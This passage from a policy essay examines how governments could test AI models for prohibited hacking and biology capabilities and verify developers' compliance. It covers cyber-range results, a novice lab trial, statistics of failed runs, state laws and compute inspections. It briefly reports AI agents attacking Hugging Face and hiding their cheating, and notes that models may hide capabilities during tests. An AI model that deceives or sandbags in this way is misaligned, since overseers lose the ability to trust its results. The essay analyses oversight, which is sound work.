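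Neither result is an offence under California's SB 53. Stelling and colleagues point out that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. An inspector would therefore audit the company's procedures to check whether it had run the tests it promised.

For open-weight models, only the test with safeguards off matters, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. For a hosted model, the regulator needs tests with safeguards on and off, because customers use the guarded model but a thief who copied the weights could run it without safeguards.

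### A hardened company network

AISI runs its most realistic hacking tests on cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built simulated networks where a model tries to carry out an entire attack by itself. The builders of its earlier ranges left a weak path for the model to find. The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

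The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separately managed groups of Windows machines and accounts, for the corporate side, the administrators and the researchers. The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

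Each model started on a computer connected to the network and loaded with standard hacking tools, but it had no account on the network. The single objective AISI gave it was to take control of the research group's Windows machines by obtaining the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave no advice on how to do this.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, though one took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour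 in its earlier ranges.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with them on. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly on simulated machines. The software also lacked the latest security updates. A router error let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge.

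Other differences from real life are harder to score. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer places to attack and nobody to trick into giving up a password. It also had none of the forgotten old machines found in real companies, which often give attackers an easy way in.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the "Critical" level. This seems right for the second half of OpenAI's definition, which covers new attacks on hardened targets by a model given only a goal. The first half requires exploits for many real critical systems, and a test on one simulated company is weak evidence of that. If a criminal charge depended on the words "well-defended network", the developer's lawyers would certainly cite the router and the lack of defenders.

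Irregular, an outside testing company, had reached a different result when it examined GPT-6 Astra in September. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both results may be correct, since the targets differed and the router fault helped the models in AISI's test. But a regulator who had taken Irregular's finding as proof that Astra couldn't break into a hardened network would have had reason to reconsider in December.

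Irregular also tested evasion, and Astra, the newer model, scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this measures how well a model avoids detection, AISI left out the human defenders who would have tested the skill in which Astra had improved least. I would therefore be cautious about assuming that Astra could repeat its 12 successes against a bank whose staff watch the network all night.

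### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work behind making a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

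All 153 participants got the same four hours of training in using AI. A random draw then put 77 of them in a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. The virus was harmless and made cells glow green. Staff explained the goals but not the methods, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones.

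The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

This null result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with a model that lowers the success rate and with one that makes success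 two and a half times as likely.

The other measurements suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3% succeeded. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked across the four main tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measures they had registered in advance.

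The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most beginners competent at producing viruses within eight weeks. It can't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, or how much the models of December 2026 would help a beginner. Hong and colleagues say that the result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Participants worked in a fully stocked laboratory and did each task separately, so even the nine who finished did not show that they could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

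Small samples would also make a legal threshold unreliable. Suppose a law covers a model if at least 5 of 20 graduates succeed with it and no more than 1 of 20 succeeds without it. If the model raises the true success rate from 5% to 25%, the group using it will reach five successes in about 59% of trials, and the other group will have at most one in about 74%. Both conditions are met in only about 43% of trials, so the law would fail to cover the model more often than not.

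### The arithmetic of absence

When a model tests itself against a simulated network, testers can run it far more often than they can recruit graduates. But even a long series of failures leaves some room for success. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that testers cannot reject at the usual 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

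(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If a model never succeeds in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 runs without a success, the upper limit is therefore about 1%.

If a model succeeds at a prohibited task in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A developer could truthfully report 300 failures in 300 runs of such a model, even though a criminal who made 100 attempts would probably succeed.

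| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 runs about $5 million. Failed runs might cost more, because the model would keep going until it reached its time or spending limit. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on research could afford 30,000 runs, but a university department probably couldn't afford 300.

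The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of success and the result of one does not affect the next. But after a failed attempt, real attackers reword the request, keep any password they have obtained, or copy a trick from somebody who got further. Once a method works, they can repeat it, so later attempts may succeed almost every time. A success rate measured over identical runs therefore probably understates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

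Testers can unknowingly break the assumption that runs are independent. If they give a model the same badly worded instructions 300 times, every run shares the same defect, and the series provides little more information than one trial. Varying the instructions, tools and starting points brings the runs closer to independence. Defenders have an advantage with a hosted model because the company behind it can close an attacker's account after the fifth attempt, but nobody can do that to a person running an open-weight model at home.

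### Weak elicitation

The arithmetic is also valid only if the testers made a serious effort to get the best performance from the model. AISI acknowledged that better software around the model, bigger budgets or human guidance could all improve its results on Zero Energy. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although a criminal using one would almost certainly stay to guide it.

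The biology trial shows how much effort can vary. Some participants in the AI group barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph of sick-looking cells is an obvious thing to ask about. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped. Clumsy use is part of what the law should measure if a threshold concerns ordinary novices, but it makes the test unreliable if the threshold concerns the most a model can do.

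Testers may also miss a capability that appears in the next version of a model. In May, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an industrial control system. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed another range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Both versions had the same name, so a certificate that identified only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered the newer one before anyone had tested it. A certificate should identify the exact weights and the tools connected to them.

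Some models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case a poor score may reflect concealment, not inability.

### Tests that become too easy

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Models have also achieved full scores on other tests. Claude Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another set, ExploitBench.

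A perfect score is less of a problem when applying a legal threshold than when ranking models. If the law sets the threshold at 60%, a model that scores 100% has crossed it. It becomes a problem when the regulator wants to set a second, higher threshold, as Anthropic has done with CB-2, and has no test hard enough to separate the models on either side. The regulator would need to start building the next test before a model beats the current one, which is expensive and means guessing how quickly capabilities will grow.

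Secret tasks would keep a test valid for longer because developers could not train on them, even by accident. Secrecy would also make the result harder to challenge in court, though a judge could let an independent expert examine the tasks in confidence.

### Developers grading themselves

The companies whose models are being tested still make most of these choices. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve safety frameworks they examined scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a bad test result would change what a company does.

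The problem is worst with safeguards, because the developer usually chooses the attacks. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% comes from its own collection of jailbreak tests. OpenAI also sensibly uses outside testers and checks that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds no longer work, but an attacker will look for one that isn't in the collection. The other 8.5% also matters, because if each jailbreak in a similar set had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

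Self-testing has some advantages. The developer knows the model best, can fine-tune it for a task, and can test it for months before release, whereas AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for testing only from 10 to 13 November. A company may also give itself an unflattering grade, as OpenAI did when it rated the model "Critical". A good arrangement would let the developer do much of the elicitation while an outsider chooses the tasks, watches the runs and grades the results.

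Under US policy, testing a model for prohibited capabilities is still voluntary. In October, federal agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency recommended independent testing of frontier models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

### Who should carry the burden of proof

Sceptics of capability limits can fairly conclude that no test will ever prove a model safe, but tests are much better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. One genuine success on a fair task proves that the model can do it, and repeated successes show that it does so reliably. By the same calculation as before, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% under AISI's conditions, with 95% confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because AISI counted only the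 runs that finished.

Proving that a model has a capability is therefore much easier than proving that it lacks one. If a regulator must prove that a capability is present before it can act, a careful test can provide the proof, but the model stays on sale until somebody thinks of the right task and tries hard enough. If the developer must prove that the capability is absent, it can never quite succeed, and a strict regulator could block every general-purpose model.

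The burden of proof should depend on what the state wants to do. To fine or imprison anyone, the state should have to prove that the model had the prohibited capability and, unless the law is one of strict liability, that the developer knew. But before a powerful model is released, the developer should have to show that it tested properly for prohibited capabilities, much as a drug company must run trials before it sells a medicine, because the developer has the model, the money and most of the information.

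OpenAI did something like this with Astra. In August, before releasing the model, it announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra was at the "Critical" level, and it acted on that possibility without waiting for proof. A regulator that needed proof that Astra could break into a hardened target would have had no grounds to act after Irregular's evaluation in September, and AISI's evidence did not appear until December.

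Developers will object that nobody can tell when they have tested a model properly. The regulator can answer this by fixing the procedure in advance, including the kind of task, the number of runs, the minimum spending on elicitation and the highest acceptable success rate. For a catastrophic capability, it might require 3,000 varied runs without a success. A developer that passed could release that version of the model and would not be punished for an honest mistake. It would have to hand over the records of every run, including those that crashed, because a company that could choose which runs to count could get almost any model through the test.

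The developer would also need to know what kind of argument the law accepts. Companies increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model lacks the dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards prevent harm even if it has the ability. Under the EU's imagery ban, developers can usually rely on an argument from safeguards. Under a ban on ability alone, only the first kind of argument would count, and the developer of GPT-6.2 Astra can no longer make that argument about hacking.

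Placing this burden on every developer would favor the largest ones. A capability law could reduce that advantage with a rebuttable presumption like the one in the EU AI Act. Above a computing or spending limit, the developer would have to test the model before release and pay for an independent tester. Below it, the regulator would first have to produce some evidence, such as a successful attack that an outside red-teamer can repeat in front of an official. Such a demonstration should also reopen a large developer's case, even if its model has passed many earlier tests.

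## Inspecting developers and data centres

A capability test measures what one version of a model could do on the day of the test. It doesn't show whether the developer has a stronger, untested model, or whether customers are using the version that passed. To find out, inspectors have to examine the developer itself, including its documents, computers and staff, and American states have started with the documents.

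### Three state laws

SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois all put their heaviest duties on developers that exceed the same computing and revenue thresholds. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. In California and Illinois, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

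AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk of a model used inside the company getting around human oversight. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

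Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which California defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. It is unclear whether the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face qualified. The attack apparently injured nobody, so the deception clause is the most likely to apply. The agents hid their cheating, and the test they were in was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the risk had materially increased.

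| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Registration from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |

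SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the only one of the three to require an audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to do so on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

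The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance, so an auditor could approve a developer without testing its models, even though CSIS describes the state as having made third-party evaluation a hard obligation. The developer is also allowed to redact the auditor's report before state officials read it.

New York's law doesn't require audits, but the state's regulator can add to the rules. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could, for example, require follow-up reports after an incident or copies of safety frameworks, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 before passing it. California's Department of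 Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislators.

The New York office is still small; Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Developers must register with it by 1 January 2027, and the state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Narayan suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators (2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

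### What California can and cannot check

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. One aim is to gather evidence for later laws, because legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too soon or leave the public exposed if they wait.

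So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Officials can check that a framework exists and covers all ten subjects, and compare it with the report on each new model. If a company's framework commits it to a biological weapons test before every release and the report doesn't mention one, the company needs to explain why. Officials can also compare an incident report with what victims or employees say. A company that makes a materially false statement about its risks breaks the law unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

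The Act gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to enter a building, read test logs or question staff. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, but the Act doesn't require it to show that text to anyone. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it through an investigation, but would need a reason to open one. The state also has no independent way to tell whether a model's training passed 10^26 operations, since the developer holds the records. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, because it told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

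Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step, but acknowledge that California needs stronger evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. (One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.) Their judgement is fair for a law meant to collect evidence. However, it would be a poor way to enforce a prohibited list, because a company that had built a forbidden model would have every reason to leave it out of its own reports.

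### Licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, would give outsiders much more access. It would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The IVO could see unredacted records, use the developer's systems and talk to its staff, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally.

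An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company followed its framework. An IVO would also check whether the framework is good enough, so a company couldn't pass by promising very little. The IVO would report its findings at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften them first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to assess the response. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

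The standard IVOs would apply is less convincing. Under the bill, a developer has reduced risk enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent IVOs could examine the same evidence and disagree.

Developers would also choose and pay the organisations that judge them. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest to limit the harm this could do, and the government could order a second assessment to check the first. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take the work without some immunity, but with this much, the threat of losing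 their licence would be their main incentive to be careful.

The bill would also let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs, officials will need the power to lower the threshold.

### Large training runs and small experiments

Auditors and IVOs rely heavily on a company's written records, but inspectors can physically count chips. If each chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip manages during training, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The developer would need a supplier able to deliver that many specialised chips. It would also need a large building and a power contract, because the chips alone would draw more than 20 megawatts.

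Research on better algorithms can use far less computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. About half also took less than around 10^21 operations in total, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

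A regulator may therefore be able to verify a limit on training, but it can't promise to detect every discovery that makes training more efficient. However, researchers eventually need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

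These limits would be much harder to verify than California's threshold. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about five weeks, so the smallest monitored runs would be close to the size that inspectors can't reliably find. The upper limit is far easier to check, but it would stop developers from training a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 x 10^24 operations.

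### Twenty-eight mechanisms and six layers

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing banned AI research. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five with the use of known chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers argue for halting the development of superintelligence, but openly identifies which mechanisms are weak or unready.

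Baker and colleagues proposed a more compact scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), with six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, a violation would escape them all less than 2% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because one weakness, such as an incomplete list of chips, could affect several layers.

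### Records and chips

Training records are the easiest place to start. A developer can log each job on its computers, including the chips used, how long the job ran and which model it produced. An inspector can then add up the compute used for each model. Developers could start logging immediately, and Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires declarations and access to facility records. However, the log would reveal a good deal about a company's plans, and inspectors would need other evidence to confirm that it is accurate.

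Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, a way to check a developer's log of the jobs its chips have run. Inspectors first establish how many chips the developer has. They then check that the log is accurate and work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. To check an entry, they can rerun part of the job on other computers and compare the result with the recorded one. This exposes code and data to whoever runs those computers. Two rival governments would therefore need a data centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A company and its national regulator should find it easier to agree on one.

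Inspectors can count chips by visiting a data centre, comparing the hardware with purchase records and installing cameras to confirm that nothing leaves. This needs no new technology, but it lets foreigners or officials into a sensitive building. Chips could instead report their location, using the time that signals take to travel between the chip and servers in known places. This would avoid the visit and might reveal only the chip's general area, but it requires new or modified hardware with better protection against tampering.

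Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. Power use and memory traffic offer clues, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify a determined state's work from such outside measurements. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text users send and receive, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model efficiently across many groups. Inspectors would examine the cables and infer that the chips can't efficiently take part in a large training run, without reading any code. Existing equipment would need only minor changes.

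Another proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They warned that the vast majority of the approaches in their report needed years of research. But they said physical access can often replace missing technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors could start sooner than one that insists on remote monitoring.

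### Matching the model in service to the one tested

A test certificate is of little use if customers are using a different model from the one tested, which could easily have happened with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

To check that a developer is serving customers the same model that testers examined, an inspector can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the exact weights and software in each case. If the hashes match, the files are the same, and the inspector doesn't need to see the weights. But the developer must also prove that the files it presents are the ones running, so the check has to happen inside a protected part of the chip that neither side can alter. Some Nvidia chips already have such a feature. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this check soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

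A hash changes completely if the developer alters a single weight, so every small fix would need a new certificate or at least an explanation. A regulator could allow minor updates after a shorter test.

### Auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

An inspector on site can notice things that a log doesn't record, such as a team that has stopped discussing its work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at leading AI companies. A resident auditor could attend meetings, read plans and ask why a group suddenly needs 10,000 more chips. The auditor would infer from many months of ordinary work whether the company's official account is complete. A government could introduce this quickly if it could recruit people who understand the work and don't expect to take a job at the company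 soon afterwards. This method probably exposes more trade secrets than any of the others.

Scher proposes having an AI system scan a developer's code for auditors and report only what is relevant to compliance, for example that a program contains a new training method. Similar tools already look for bugs. Before relying on such a system, inspectors would need proof that it had scanned all the code and that nobody had manipulated it.

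Inspectors could use interviews now. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question staff at a facility, and inspectors of AI developers could ask engineers separately which models they had worked on and compare the answers. They would learn what the engineers are willing to say, and might find contradictions worth investigating. Lie detectors add little because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for their staff.

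Employers can also ask several staff from different divisions to sign a statement that no forbidden project exists. This costs almost nothing. Scher considers it ineffective against a highly competent violator, but signing makes it harder for an honest employee to ignore a forbidden project.

Whistleblowers are among the most promising sources of information because they can reveal projects that inspectors didn't know to look for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an international treaty, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A whistleblower's report exposes much less than routine monitoring does, since it discloses one suspected violation, but regulators can't schedule such reports or treat their absence as proof of compliance.

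SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a serious danger to the Attorney General, and large developers must let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An engineer who runs the data centre would usually know more about an undeclared training run. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation, but SB 53's special protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule does not apply. A law that limits training should protect whistleblowers among everyone who works on training, including contractors.

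### One developer and a limit on training

Suppose a law forbids training any model with more than 10^26 operations, and a regulator asks a declared developer to show that it obeyed last year. The developer has 50,000 chips, each able to perform at most 10^15 operations a second. Real training is slower, but the regulator should calculate with this top speed because it needs to know the most the chips could have done.

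Over a year, the chips provide 438 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 x 10^27 operations. The developer could therefore have broken the limit many times over. Inspectors can't tell whether it did from the size of its data centre, so they have to rely on the log.

According to the log, the company's largest model took 4 x 10^25 operations of initial training and another 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The regulator adds these together, just as SB 53 counts later training towards the total. The declared total is 5 x 10^25, half the limit. If the model was built from an older one, the regulator must add that model's training as well.

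The inspectors now pick random slices of chip time and check each against the log, by repeating the work or by confirming that the chips were idle. If *n* slices all match, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that no more than about 3/*n* of the year's chip time has a false description. In the worst case, all of that time went into the largest model. The developer passes if

declared total + (3/*n*) × yearly capacity < limit.

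After 100 matching slices, at most 3% of the capacity, or 4.7 x 10^25 operations, is in doubt. Adding the declared 5 x 10^25 gives 9.7 x 10^25, just under the limit. After only 75 slices, the amount in doubt would be 6.3 x 10^25 and the developer would fail, even though the inspectors had found nothing wrong. A developer with ten times as many chips would need about ten times as many checks. The regulator could reduce the number of checks with other evidence, such as slow connections that rule out large runs in part of the data centre.

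| Claim | Evidence | What the regulator still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has 50,000 chips | Visits, purchase records, cameras | That it used no others, including rented ones |
| The log is accurate | 100 random checks | That a check would expose a false entry, and that the computers used for checking are sound |
| The largest model took 5 x 10^25 operations | Logs and saved copies of the model | That the history of any older model it started from is complete |
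| No other project exists | Interviews, signed statements, whistleblower channels | That somebody who knew would speak |

The list of chips matters most, because the calculation covers only the chips on it. Sales records from chip makers and bills from cloud companies would help the regulator check that the list is complete, since neither comes from the developer. Even a perfect result would show only that the model was below the computing limit, so the regulator would still need a capability test to know whether it was dangerous.

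### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers can reasonably object that inspectors might leak their secrets. A stolen set of weights could be worth billions of dollars, and a foreign inspector may also be a spy. Scher and colleagues admit that verifying their treaty could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would surrender America's lead in AI. Automated checks that report only violations would reduce the risk, as would having inspectors read documents on site. These safeguards are probably enough for domestic law, because banks and drug companies already open their records to regulators. Between the United States and China, the safeguards depend on technology that neither country has built and tested to the other's satisfaction.

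A treaty can also create inspection powers that governments never use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the accused state can't refuse. No country has made such a demand, according to Scher. The power may still deter cheating, but an AI treaty with a similar power would be relying on an untested method.

Some mechanisms also invade the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Monitoring how customers use a model means scanning their questions and the answers, and software on researchers' computers could record most of their working day. Scher accepts that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The proposed remedy is to let software do the scanning and involve a human only when it finds something suspicious. AI companies already scan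 for prohibited uses, so this is a smaller change than it sounds, but a false alarm that brings a government inspector is more serious than one that blocks an answer.

How intrusive inspections are should depend on what the law forbids. Checking a limit on training requires chip counts, logs and repeating some of the work, but not reading customers' conversations. Checking a ban on research requires finding out what people are thinking about and testing on small machines. Scher's catalogue lists monitored computers, secured offices and sting operations for this purpose. A legislature that wants to protect privacy has a strong reason to limit training first and restrict research only if that proves inadequate.

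Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest companies. Illinois will divide the expense of running its law among the large developers, and the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs only for companies spending billions. A resident auditor or 100 repeated computing jobs would be a real burden for smaller developers, but they also have fewer chips. A company that couldn't reach the limit in a year using all its chips could need to prove only how many it has and the history of the models it started from.

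## The delay between a capability's appearance and its restriction

Tests and inspections can enforce a limit only once it exists. Suppose that in January a developer trains a model that can break into hospital networks. The developer's testers notice the capability in February and tell the regulator in March. Officials finish writing a rule in September, and it applies from December. The following April, an inspector finds a company that has been breaking the rule since it took effect.

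The detection lag is the two months when the regulator didn't know about the capability. The total delay, *L*, is the eleven months from January to December, when anyone could legally build, sell or publish such a model. The four months from December to April are a separate problem, because the regulator had a rule by then but hadn't found the company breaking it. A government can be good at finding new capabilities and bad at finding breaches, or the reverse.

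### Why regulators learn late about capabilities

A developer usually has a model for some time before outsiders can test it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, publishes its measurements only once a model is public, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that a model its developer considers too dangerous to sell still exists on the company's computers, where somebody could steal it.

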